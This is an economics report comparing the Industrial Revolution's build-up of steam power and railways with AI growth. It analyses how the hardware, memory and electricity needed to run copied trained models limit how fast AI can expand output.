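# Copying Trained Models and Building Physical Capital: How Gradual Can AI-Driven Growth Be?

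## What the comparison claims and the terms it needs

The Industrial Revolution was the shift from hand work and muscle power to machine production that began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the coming decades to it. Some of these comparisons concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do any cognitive task as well as skilled people. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, as expecting AGI to amount to ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, "unfolding over a decade instead of a century".

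One common reason for expecting a decade rather than a century concerns physical capital, the durable things used in production that people must make one at a time. On this account, industrial growth was gradual because it depended on such capital. Each steam engine needed its own iron and fitters, so a country with a thousand engines could get to two thousand only by building another thousand. A trained AI model is software. Its developer spends heavily once, on training, which produces a file of numbers, the model weights, that anyone with access can copy in minutes. If growth depends on something that can be copied this easily, the limit that slowed industrial growth no longer applies, and AI growth need not be gradual.

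Economists have also backed this argument. *AI and the Economy* (2026) treats AI as a form of capital with a high fixed cost of development and a low cost of replication, unlike conventional capital, which is often limited by physical capacity. The copies may also do work that used to need people. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, the research institute Epoch AI concludes that the main lesson of the literature on very fast growth is that AI labour accumulates far more easily than human labour, and that the resulting growth of the workforce drives the acceleration in a range of standard models. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, count the rapid expansion of an AI workforce among three forces that could speed up growth about tenfold. This is a bigger claim than that a tool can be copied cheaply. Skilled workers took even longer to produce than engines, because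 somebody had to raise and teach each one.

The reply is that software runs on capital too. A file of weights produces nothing until a chip runs it, and the chip needs a building and electricity. People have to build all of these, as they had to build the engines. An October 2, 2026 estimate on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page is that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once (or billions, with efficient open models). That is a very large workforce, but the estimate is based on the amount of hardware, and another copy of the file would not add an agent.

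The reply also covers capital unrelated to computers. An AI system may design a drug or a bridge, but turning the design into output still requires a laboratory or a cement works. *Explosive growth from substitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states this version of the objection, that AI might speed up its own progress dramatically but growth would still have to wait for "non-AI capital that takes time to accumulate".

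### Designs, skills and machines

Both sides rely on a distinction that Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, put at the centre of growth theory. A good is rival if its use by one firm or person precludes its use by another, and non-rival if one person's use doesn't limit anyone else's. An engine is rival, but its design is non-rival because, once an engineer has drawn it, any number of workshops can build from it at the same time. Copying the drawing costs next to nothing compared with making it. Romer contrasts the design with the ability to add, which is tied to a human body that cannot be in two places at once. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first.

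Trained models do not fit this contrast, because the ability to add (or to debug a program) can now be copied like a design. But each running copy takes up a share of some chip's time, which nobody else can use while the copy runs.

In Romer's account, a firm with non-rival inputs still needs rival ones. In his example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with a $10 million factory and 100 workers. To make 200,000 a year, it can reuse the design but needs a second factory and another 100 workers. If it also doubled the engineering and got a 30-megabyte drive as a result, doubling all the inputs would triple the storage produced, which economists call increasing returns to scale. This supports the copying argument, although the firm still has to pay for both factories.

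For AI, the engineering hours correspond to training, the computation that produces a model. The factory corresponds to the hardware for inference, the computation that each run of the model takes. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of graphics chips, while one running copy takes only a few dozen. If the model stays the same, output rises in proportion to inference compute (compute is computing capacity, or its use), so running twice as many copies takes twice the compute. Extra chips can also be used to train a better model. On Epoch's rough estimate of how training and inference trade off, doubling both would about quadruple output, at least over a limited range. That would make growth accelerate, but in Epoch's growth model each round of acceleration starts with more chips.

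Lead time and doubling time are easy to confuse when asking how fast chips can be added. A project's lead time runs from the decision to build something to the moment it works at useful capacity. A doubling time is how long a growing quantity, such as the total number of chips in use, takes to double. If every data center took two years to build, but builders started twice as many each year as the year before, capacity would still eventually double about every year. Doubling times can differ widely. According to *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024), data volume, processing power and bandwidth double every two to three years, while world output doubles every 20 to 30 years.

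The same paper includes both the argument and the reply in one model. Its hardware is everything that performs physical action, including muscles, machines and computers. Its software is everything that supplies instructions, including human thought and digital programs. Because copying costs almost nothing, digital software expands to fill the available compute, and then expands further only when the compute or the programs improve. Machines are rival, and someone must build each new one. The model therefore accepts the reply's point that AI needs capital. Growiec and colleagues still expect full automation and an acceleration of growth by an order of magnitude, far beyond industrial growth, because people can keep adding machines and compute without limit, which they cannot do with human brains. The remaining dispute is over how fast the capital can grow and how tightly output depends on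 it.

### How much slow capital holds back output

Growth accounting splits the growth of output into three parts:

output growth = capital share × capital growth + labour share × labour growth + TFP growth

The shares are the fractions of income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth left over after counting the contributions of capital and labour. For example, if capital earns 30% of income and labour 70%, and capital grows by 4% a year, labour by 1% and TFP by 1.1%, then output grows by 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 + 1.1 = 3.0%. If capital growth rises to 10% and the rest stays the same, output grows by 4.8%. Slow building therefore holds growth down, but at these shares each extra percentage point of capital growth adds only 0.3 points to output growth, and TFP can rise quickly while capital does not.

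The equation is bookkeeping and does not identify causes. Romer points out that technological change gives firms their incentive to keep accumulating capital, so some of the growth attributed to capital would not have happened without the inventions. AI also fits the equation's categories awkwardly. More chips count as capital, copies that replace employees look like labour, and a better model on the same chips appears as TFP. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* goes further and argues that standard growth models will not give reliable answers about AI. That seems too strong for this equation, because anyone can check the sum as long as the person doing it states which category each change belongs in.

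A more serious limit is that the calculation holds the shares constant. This does little harm for small changes. If one input grew a hundredfold the shares would move, and the result would depend on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input replaces another. The usual formula is the constant-elasticity (CES) production function, which Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use for capital and labour. For any two inputs X and S it reads

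Y = [a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·S^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where Y is output, a is the weight on X, and σ is the elasticity. At σ = 1 the formula turns into X^a · S^(1−a). Give the two inputs equal weights, start everything at 1, hold X fixed and let S grow:

| Elasticity σ | Output when S grows 10-fold | Output when S grows 100-fold | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
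| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

If S is AI labour and X is everything it needs to work with, the bottom row represents the copying argument and the top row represents the reply to it. At an elasticity of 0.5, the first tenfold increase in S yields most of the possible gain in output, and the next tenfold increase adds very little. If X also grew a hundredfold, output would grow a hundredfold at any elasticity, so the ceiling on output holds only while X is fixed.

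The evidence on which row applies comes from the past. Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity between capital and labour at no more than 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite an estimate by Young of around 0.4 to 0.5. At 0.4, the hundredfold case gives less than 1.6 times the output. But each elasticity applies to a particular pair of inputs. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, digital software substitutes easily for human thinking, but the two together substitute poorly for hardware, so the elasticity can be high for office work and low for factories. The elasticity between capital and labour can also change. Jones and Tonetti note that it does so once firms can automate more tasks, and Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines became good enough substitutes for labour to reproduce themselves.

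### Three meanings of "gradual"

People who call industrial growth gradual may mean that the capital stock grew slowly, as measured by its doubling time. The argument about building capital one unit at a time depends on this meaning.

They may also mean that a long time passed between an invention and its largest effect. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that the gains from steam came only after 1830, because the sectors that used it early on were a small part of the economy. Stanford HAI's *What previous industrial revolutions can reveal about US-China race AI leadership* describes a similar delay in iron, where Cort's puddling process made wrought iron cheap in the late 1700s but had its real effect on growth only from about 1815, after precision machining and iron machinery had spread. Electric motors took about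 fifty years to transform factory production, and Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* attributes part of that delay to the need to redesign factories and all their equipment. A shortage of motors does not explain such a delay, and faster construction would not have removed all of it. AI's effects could be delayed for a related reason. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the large gains must wait until people have automated the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that hold back all the others.

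Or they may mean that total output shows no visible break. By that standard, the Industrial Revolution is a less obvious example of gradual growth than the comparison implies. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* gives 1760 as its conventional starting date but puts the rise in world output growth only around 1850. The change was sharper in Britain alone. *Explosive growth from substitution* summarises a 2025 study by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, which found that growth there turned steeply upward around 1800 and that wages then rose more in 60 years than in the previous 200.

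In debates about AI, this last meaning has a specific test. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who says "slow takeoff" implies that output doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two. Those doublings correspond to growth of about 9% and 41% a year, compared with 2.3 to 3.5% for a world economy that doubles every 20 to 30 years. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, cites Christiano's slow takeoff as resembling the Industrial Revolution but "10x-100x faster". Hassabis's forecast of a decade in place of a century falls within that range, so the same forecast can be considered slow or an upheaval depending on the conversation.

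Anyone estimating how gradual AI-driven growth will be therefore has to say which meaning of "gradual" they are using. If a data center takes two years to build, that is evidence about how fast the capital stock grows, but it doesn't settle how long firms will take to reorganise around AI or whether total output will show a break.

This report begins with the history of industrial capital, because the comparison depends on why that capital grew as it did. It then covers what copying a model provides and how fast people can build the computing capacity to run the copies. Because building is slow, the report next examines how much AI can do without new hardware and how much the wider economy can do without new plant. It ends with whether AI can shorten the time it takes to build.

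## How fast steam engines, mills and railways were built, and what held them back

Steam engines are the easiest industrial capital to count, because historians have estimated their total power from surviving records. Thomas Newcomen's engines began pumping water out of mines in the 1710s. In 1769 James Watt patented a design that needed far less coal, and from the 1780s he and his partner Matthew Boulton also sold engines that could turn machinery. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) used the historian John Kanefsky's estimates of British horsepower to calculate how much steam added to economic growth. The table gives Kanefsky's figures for steam and water power, the doubling times calculated from them, and Crafts's estimates of what one horsepower of steam cost a textile mill per year.

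| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Years steam took to double since the previous date | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | – | £33.5 (mine pump) |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 14 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 14 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 11 | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 17 | £4.0 (in 1910) |

Over the whole period, steam power grew by about 5% a year. The British economy grew by 0.6% a year in 1760–80 and by 2.4% in 1831–73, so steam always grew faster than the economy. It was slow in the sense that it started tiny and took about a century to become large.

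These figures are less reliable than they look. For the eighteenth century, Kanefsky had a list of individual engines. *Explanation of the Database* (Kanefsky 2024) describes the current version of that list, which records when each engine was first erected but usually not what happened to it later. For 1870, he had a government survey of factories. He interpolated between those dates, so the 1830 number is the weakest in the table. The 1830 column in Crafts's working paper does not add up to its printed total, and the journal version, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2004), gives 165,000 for both steam and water.

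The early figures are also in a different unit, nominal horsepower, which engineers calculated from the size of the cylinder. From 1850, Crafts uses indicated horsepower, which measures the power an engine actually delivered. For old engines, indicated horsepower was about one and a half times nominal horsepower. Converting the 1830 figure at that rate would lengthen the doubling time after 1830 from 11 years to 13.

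The figures in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (Bottomley, 2024) would instead shorten the doubling time before 1870. Bottomley searched newspapers, trade directories and engine makers' registers for the county of Suffolk and found nearly three times the horsepower that the 1870 survey recorded there. The survey deliberately left out flour mills and waterworks, and it missed many of the factories it was meant to cover. Bottomley thinks Kanefsky corrected for far too little of this, and puts national capacity in 1870 at about 3.3 million horsepower, 60% above Kanefsky's estimate. Scaling up from Suffolk is the weak step, because the county had less than 0.2% of the steam power in the survey, and inspectors may have recorded the big cotton mills of Lancashire more fully than Suffolk's breweries and machine shops. Bottomley answers that the Suffolk inspector was unusually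 diligent, so his colleagues probably missed more. If Bottomley is right and the other figures stand, steam capacity doubled every 9 years between 1830 and 1870 and every 24 years after that.

### How much steam added to growth

Crafts applies the growth accounting equation to output per worker and gives steam its own terms:

steam's contribution = steam's income share × growth of steam capital per worker + gain from cheaper steam power

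From 1870 to 1910, income from steam engines made up about 2.2% of national income, and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying the two gives the engines' contribution to growth, 0.09 percentage points a year.

The second term is productivity growth in the supply of steam power. Nobody recorded this directly, so Crafts infers it from the "social saving", which is the extra money it would have taken to supply the same power with the older version of the technology. At 1900 prices, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Multiplying the difference of £3.9 by the 9.659 million horsepower in place in 1910 gives £37.67 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, this is about 0.05 percentage points a year, which brings the total for stationary engines to 0.14.

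| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total, 2003 paper | Total with steamships, 2004 article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

*Percentage points added to yearly growth in output per worker.*

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, estimates that output per worker grew by a little less than 0.4% a year in the sixty years after 1770, so steam supplied about a twentieth of that growth in the early nineteenth century. His growth accounts for 1831–73 imply a rate somewhat above 1%, of which steam's 0.38 percentage points would be about a third. Information technology added 0.68 points a year in the United States in 1974–90, more than steam did in any period. Crafts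 estimates that American price statistics exaggerate that figure by nearly 0.2 points, but the corrected figure is still higher than steam's.

Whether these numbers understate steam's contribution depends partly on what it is compared with. Robert Fogel, who made the social saving famous with his work on American railroads, would count only the second term, since money not spent on engines would have earned a normal return elsewhere. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, traces the disagreement to the difference between asking how much a technology contributed and asking how much more it contributed than the next-best investment would have. Measured against the next-best investment, steam's contribution looks very small. G. N. von Tunzelmann calculated that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine.

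Bottomley objects that such calculations assume something else could always have done the work at a higher price. London's sewage system used four pumping stations with a combined 2,528 horsepower. An above-average waterwheel gave about 40, and the sewers were nowhere near enough falling water to do the job. Even the market town of Bury St Edmunds found in 1858 that its river could not power the pumping of its water supply, though an engine of about 8 horsepower could. This objection is serious for von Tunzelmann's figure but weaker against Crafts's, because his later savings compare new steam engines with old ones. Crafts also leaves out any gains that steam brought to other industries, which he thinks were negligible before 1850 and possibly important afterwards. Adding them would make steam's effect larger and, if anything, move its peak later. Bottomley's extra horsepower would also raise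 the 1850–70 figure for stationary engines, perhaps from 0.12 to 0.2, but it would not make steam's effect large before 1830.

### The railways grew much faster

The first major railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track, including the main trunk routes, and by 1855 its railway capital equalled 30% of a year's GDP. Railway capital per worker grew by 22.8% a year between 1830 and 1850, doubling about every three years. Over the same period, stationary-engine horsepower per worker grew by 4.2% a year and took about 17 years to double.

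Railways grew faster partly because they started near zero, where anything can double quickly for a while. But stationary steam had also started near zero, and it never grew this fast. Railways were also a much larger investment, requiring cuttings, bridges, stations and rolling stock as well as engines, and they drew on the same iron industry and many of the same trades. A general inability to build heavy capital quickly therefore cannot have been what slowed the spread of mill engines in the 1830s and 1840s.

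Railways contributed most to economic growth in 1850–70, after the fastest construction was over. In 1830–50 railway capital grew by 22.8% a year, but this added only 0.14 percentage points to yearly growth in output per worker because railway profits averaged just 0.6% of GDP. In 1850–70 railway capital per worker grew by only 5.9% a year, but the railways were several times larger and much more productive, and trains ran more often on existing track. Total train mileage rose from about 60 million a year in the early 1850s to 200 million by the mid-1870s. After 1870 railway capital barely grew faster than the workforce because most of the network was in place.

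### How long one engine or one line took

A large engine took about two years from order to operation. According to Crofton Beam Engines' *No 1 Engine*, the buyers of a Boulton and Watt pump on the Kennet and Avon Canal ordered it in 1810 and had it working by 1812, at a cost of £2,244. Manufacture alone could be much quicker. In a letter reprinted in Smiles's *Lives of Boulton and Watt*, Boulton expected to turn out an engine in "two or three weeks" if the workshop kept the parts ready.

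Mills and railways also took years to build. Richard Arkwright leased the site of his first water-powered cotton mill, at Cromford in Derbyshire, in 1771 and was spinning there within about two years. Parliament authorised the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which was about 31 miles long, in 1826, and it opened four years later. At that pace, a single crew would have needed some nine hundred years to lay 7,000 miles. Britain did it in little more than twenty years because many lines were built at once.

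Crafts puts the lag between Watt's engine and its main effect on productivity at about 80 years. This lag runs from a patent to a peak in the growth statistics. It includes decades in which most businesses that could have ordered an engine did not want one, and then the time that a small stock growing at 4 to 7% a year took to become large enough to matter. The lag therefore doesn't show that capital which people must make one piece at a time takes most of a century to build. Eighty years is enough for forty consecutive two-year projects, and the owners of different mines and mills did not have to wait for each other.

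Boulton's plans also suggest that weak demand limited how many engines the firm built. He meant to make 12 to 15 pumping engines and 50 rotary ones a year. At that rate, the firm would have needed about eight years to build the 500-odd engines that Adam Matthew Publications' *Industrial Revolution* credits it with by 1800, but it took about 25. The plan does not prove that the firm could have built engines that fast, and the parts were difficult to make at first. Still, a firm with customers waiting for years would not normally fall so far short of its plans.

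### Why mine and mill owners waited

Most mill owners had a cheaper source of power in water. Between 1760 and 1800 Britain added about 30,000 horsepower of steam and 50,000 of water. Owners who chose water still had to build, because the new wheels needed carpenters, ironwork, dams and channels. *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* puts the yearly cost of a horsepower at £24 to £25 for engines of the Boulton and Watt type, and a little under £15 for the best engines of the 1840s, which used the same steam in more than one cylinder. Water remained cheaper throughout, but once the gap had become trivial, manufacturers turned to steam because the good river sites were not where they wanted to expand. According to Bottomley, millers had taken nearly every site within five miles of Birmingham by 1700.

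The United States followed a similar course, with even more water power available. Steam became cheaper than water power for manufacturers in most American locations only in the 1850s, and it overtook water in total horsepower in the 1860s.

Coal was much of the expense of steam power. Newcomen's engines burned about 30 lb of coal per horsepower per hour, Watt's 12.5 lb, high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century 5 lb, and the best engines of the early twentieth century 2 lb. (Crafts's working paper misprints the unit as "per hp per year", which the 2004 article corrects.) In a mill running twelve hours a day for 300 days a year, a Watt engine would burn about 20 tons of coal per horsepower, and a mid-century engine about 8.

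Cutting coal use from 12.5 lb to 5 lb took decades of engineering. Watt's engines used steam at little more than atmospheric pressure. Higher pressure gets more work out of the same coal, but it needs a boiler that can hold it safely. Arthur Woolf and other engineers in Cornwall developed high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century because the local tin and copper mines paid a great deal for coal. By the early 1830s their improvements were saving £84,300 of coal a year. Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009), in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, report that people widely discussed the fuel economy of these engines from the start, but the engines still did not spread widely. Lancashire's mills had cheap coal, needed very regular motion, and would have had to pay more for the equipment. Crafts holds that high pressure made sense for them only after a better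 boiler was invented in the early 1840s.

So here was a design that anyone could copy, and for some thirty years most of the country had good reasons not to.

Bottomley's Suffolk evidence complicates this account. The county had only 16 known engines in 1837, but its steam power then doubled every six or seven years until at least 1870. The increase began before high-pressure engines were common in industry. Bottomley links it to cheaper coal. Coastal shipping was becoming more efficient, Ipswich opened a large new dock in 1842, and the price of coal in Suffolk fell towards its price at the mine. One farming county can't settle the national chronology, and Lancashire had had cheap coal all along. But cheap coal and efficient boilers both reduce the cost of running an engine. The Suffolk figures are also hard to reconcile with a shortage of engines, because once steam became affordable there,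 local businesses installed it almost twice as fast as the country as a whole.

The weight of coal held back steamships. A steamship crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but early marine engines burned 10 lb of coal per horsepower per hour, and on long voyages the fuel took up space needed for paying cargo. Shipyards could have built many more steamers in the 1840s, but the ships would have lost money. In 1870, steamships were still profitable only on voyages of up to about 3,500 miles. They could not profitably reach California and the Far East until the 1890s, after engines had improved and cheap steel had made hulls lighter.

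Relative prices also largely explain why steam power developed in Britain. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that high wages and cheap coal made machines profitable there that would have lost money elsewhere.

### Patents, makers and money

Watt's patent kept competitors out until 1800, and his firm charged mine owners for the coal its engines saved. Smiles describes the Cornish owners pressing Boulton to lower these dues and threatening to buy from the Hornblowers, a rival family of engineers. Newcomen's engine had carried royalties of up to £350 a year until its patent ran out in 1733. Such charges must have put off some buyers, but Watt's patent was probably not the main obstacle to the spread of steam, because the doubling time was about 14 years both before and after it expired. The yearly cost of a horsepower in Lancashire also stayed the same for thirty years, despite the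 new competition among makers.

The difficulty of building engines most plausibly held steam back through a shortage of skilled makers. Until the early 1780s only four ironworks in Britain could supply cast-iron engine cylinders, and Boulton and Watt had to build some of their own machinery to make valves and other parts accurately enough. Because the limit was the number of people and workshops able to build engines, shortening the schedule for each engine would have helped only a little. The shortage eased with time. In 1855–59 five firms in East Anglia alone made portable engines, many of them for export, with an estimated total of 40,000 horsepower. That was about a quarter of all the steam power in Britain in 1830, though the 1855–59 figure uses the more generous unit of horsepower.

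Britain wasn't short of money for engines either. At £60 per horsepower, all the steam capacity of 1830 would have cost about £10 million to buy new. National output that year was about £310 million at the prices of the 1850s, so after seventy years of growth since 1760, Britain's engines were worth roughly 3% of one year's output. Britain spent ten times that proportion on railways within 25 years. Individual mill owners may still have found it hard to borrow, and national totals don't show how often they did.

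The cost figures also give a rough idea of how much copying could have helped steam power. Suppose that engines had been free from 1830. If interest and wear came to 10% of the purchase price each year, an owner would have saved £6 of the £20.4 annual cost of a horsepower, and would still have paid about £14 for coal, attendants and repairs. Crafts's estimates of the fall in the real cost of steam power imply that technical progress achieved the same reduction by about 1853, so free engines would have brought it forward by some twenty years. Free engines in 1800 would have brought it forward by about fifty years, because the cost stagnated for the next three decades. Delivering each engine on the day it was ordered, at the normal price, would have given the buyer its use two years sooner.

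## What copying a trained model duplicates and what it does not

Even a free steam engine would have needed coal, repairs and a skilled operator. Copying a trained AI model duplicates skill like the operator's, but not the hardware or electricity needed to use it.

### From the file to a working model

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) ranked it in May as the most capable open model, close to the level OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached the previous August. Its weights are made up of 1 trillion numbers, called parameters. At four bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes (GB), which fits on a portable drive. Developers of closed models rarely publish their models' sizes, but Epoch guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is considerably larger.

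Sending 500 GB over an otherwise idle data-center link of 400 gigabits a second takes 10 seconds. At 10 gigabits a second it takes about seven minutes, and over an office line of 1 gigabit a second it takes a little more than an hour. Machines that have received the file can also pass it on. If each one sends it to one more machine per round, 16 rounds are enough for 65,000 machines. For comparison, Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks of its two leading systems, the GB200 and GB300, by the end of 2025. Each rack is a cabinet of 72 linked chips. The racks are in many places with slower links between them, so reaching all of them would probably take hours.

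The server then loads the weights from storage into the fast memory attached to the chips. A good solid-state drive reads about 7 GB a second, so loading would take 70 seconds from one drive and less from several in parallel. A single GB200 chip has about 186 GB of memory, so the weights have to be spread over at least three chips. Starting the software that passes requests to the model usually adds a few minutes. The model is then ready to work, whereas the buyers of the Kennet and Avon pump waited about two years for it to be ready.

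A copied model can immediately do everything the original can. An engine's drawings were as easy to copy as a weights file, but they left out most of the knowledge needed to build and run the engine. Somebody had to know how to bore a cylinder accurately, assemble the engine on site and keep it running, and each of these people had learned the trade separately over years.

Improvements to a model can also spread faster than improvements to physical equipment. Cornish engineers had shown by the early 1830s how to save a great deal of coal, but each mine or mill had to buy new equipment to get the saving. A developer that trains a better model of the same size can load it onto every chip it controls and give all its users the improvement that day. A bigger model needs more memory, so fewer copies fit on the same chips. Some customers also stay with an old version because they have tested their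 own software with it. Faults spread in the same way as improvements, since every copy has any weakness that training left in the weights.

A trained model's file doesn't contain everything a worker needs. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the "agent harness", a program such as Claude Code or Codex that breaks a large project into tasks a model can handle. A harness is also software, so it is just as easy to copy. But each company has to supply its own records, permission to act on its behalf, and knowledge of the habits its staff never wrote down.

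### What each running copy takes up

Epoch's figure of a few dozen chips for one running copy refers to one loaded set of weights, which can work on hundreds or thousands of separate tasks at once. Tasks are a better unit for comparisons with a workforce. Li and Bye (2026) count this way in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, defining an agent as one continuously running session of a model. From here on, "running copy" means one such session.

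Each running copy needs its own memory. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores some intermediate results for each token in a cache so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. For Kimi K2.6, the cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, or 280 megabytes for a request of 8,000 tokens and 4.5 GB for one of 128,000. A GB200 rack has 13,400 GB of memory. Once the weights are loaded, it has room for about 46,000 of the short requests or fewer than 2,900 of the long ones.

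Processing time usually runs out before memory does. To write one token, the rack has to move all 500 GB of weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. This takes 0.87 milliseconds, and a single pass can serve every session that is waiting for a token. Writing 1,000 tokens therefore takes 869 milliseconds of moving weights, plus half a millisecond for each session's own cache. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per session, including reading an 8,000-token request. Memory traffic and arithmetic can overlap, so the slower one sets the pace:

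time for 1,000 tokens each = the larger of (869 + 0.5 × sessions) and (1.5 × sessions) milliseconds

| Sessions on one rack | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Tokens per second, each session | Tokens per second, whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 seconds | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 1.3 seconds | 770 | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3 seconds | 330 | 667,000 |
| 8,000 | 12 seconds | 83 | 667,000 |

The first few hundred sessions add very little time, because the rack has to move the weights anyway. After about 870, each extra session slows down all the others and the rack produces no more text in total, so starting another copy only divides the same output among more copies.

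These are ideal speeds. Epoch AI calibrated its model against 111 test runs and found that chips reached about 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated memory speed. Accounting for those losses and some common techniques for speeding up inference, Epoch estimates that a rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second. That is enough for 8,000 copies to write 50 tokens a second each, faster than most people read.

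### How many copies the training hardware could run

When training ends, the developer can run the trained model on the same hardware. Suppose a training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the figure Epoch AI gives for xAI's Grok 4. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition. If the run lasts 100 days, the hardware averages 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

Suppose also that the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. (Many large models use only part of their weights at a time. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion.) Each active parameter takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A copy writing 50 tokens a second then takes 10¹³ FLOP per second, and

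copies = 5.8 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹³ = 5.8 million

The calculation assumes 100 days, 100 billion parameters and 50 tokens a second, but its most doubtful assumption is that chips do as much useful work when they run a model as when they train it. Kimi K2.6 allows a rough check. A GB200 rack running it writes 400,000 tokens a second, which takes 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. If the same rack were training a model at 40% of its top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a plausible rate, it would do about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. The rack therefore does about a third as much useful work when it runs the model, mainly because it also has to read eight tokens of input for every token it writes.

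Longer inputs make efficiency much worse. Epoch estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 racks together could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion with 25,000-token inputs and only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. If efficiency falls in proportion, it is about a tenth with 25,000-token inputs and a hundredth with 128,000-token inputs.

| What changes | Copies |
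|---|---|
| Nothing (starting case) | 5.8 million |
| Training took 50 days, or 200 | 12 million, or 2.9 million |
| Each copy writes 35 tokens a second, or 100 | 8.3 million, or 2.9 million |
| The model uses 32 billion parameters per token, or 300 billion | 18 million, or 1.9 million |
| Input of 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 written | 2.1 million |
| Input of 25,000 tokens | 0.6 million |
| Input of 128,000 tokens | 0.05 million |

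The estimate depends most on how much text each copy has to read, and it varies by a factor of about 40 between the shortest and longest inputs. Epoch reports that coding agents average around 25,000 tokens, so 0.6 million is the most reasonable single figure for that kind of work. The figure for the longest inputs is probably too low, because Epoch assumes for simplicity that the model reads each request from the beginning, while an agent on a long job can keep its cache from one step to the next. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that more than 95% of lookups in their benchmark of coding agents find the text already in the cache. Keeping the cache avoids rereading the text, but the cache still takes up memory, and the chips still have to read it for each new token.

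Electricity per copy varies just as widely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centers at the end of 2025, with computing power equal to 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. The training run above would need about 145,000 H100s running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, which would draw about 160 megawatts. That gives 28 watts per copy in the starting case and about 260 watts with 25,000-token inputs. Better hardware lowers the figure. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, now measures how many agents a system can run per megawatt at a speed users will accept. On that test, Nvidia claims up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt for its GB300 racks as for the older H200. This is a seller's best published result, so typical gains are likely to be smaller.

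### Why a copy is not a worker

A copy can run for 168 hours a week, while a full-time employee works about 40. Li and Bye use this difference to estimate that the agents that could run on hardware built through 2027 would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model, the figure would be 8 billion. They warn that these figures compare only hours, and that the quality of the work varies.

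Another Epoch AI estimate put the number of "digital workers" that OpenAI's hardware could run at about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It counts human-equivalent work on tasks that AI can already do. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because nearly every job includes some tasks that AI cannot do. If one copy fails at a task because the skill is missing from the weights, a million copies will generally fail too, whereas some of a million new hires might succeed because their skills differ.

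Copies also don't gain the experience that makes an employee worth more to a firm after a year than on the first day. Running a model leaves its weights unchanged, so later copies start with the same knowledge as the first. Whatever a copy works out during a job is lost afterwards unless someone saves it as text or trains a new model on it.

### The hardware overhang

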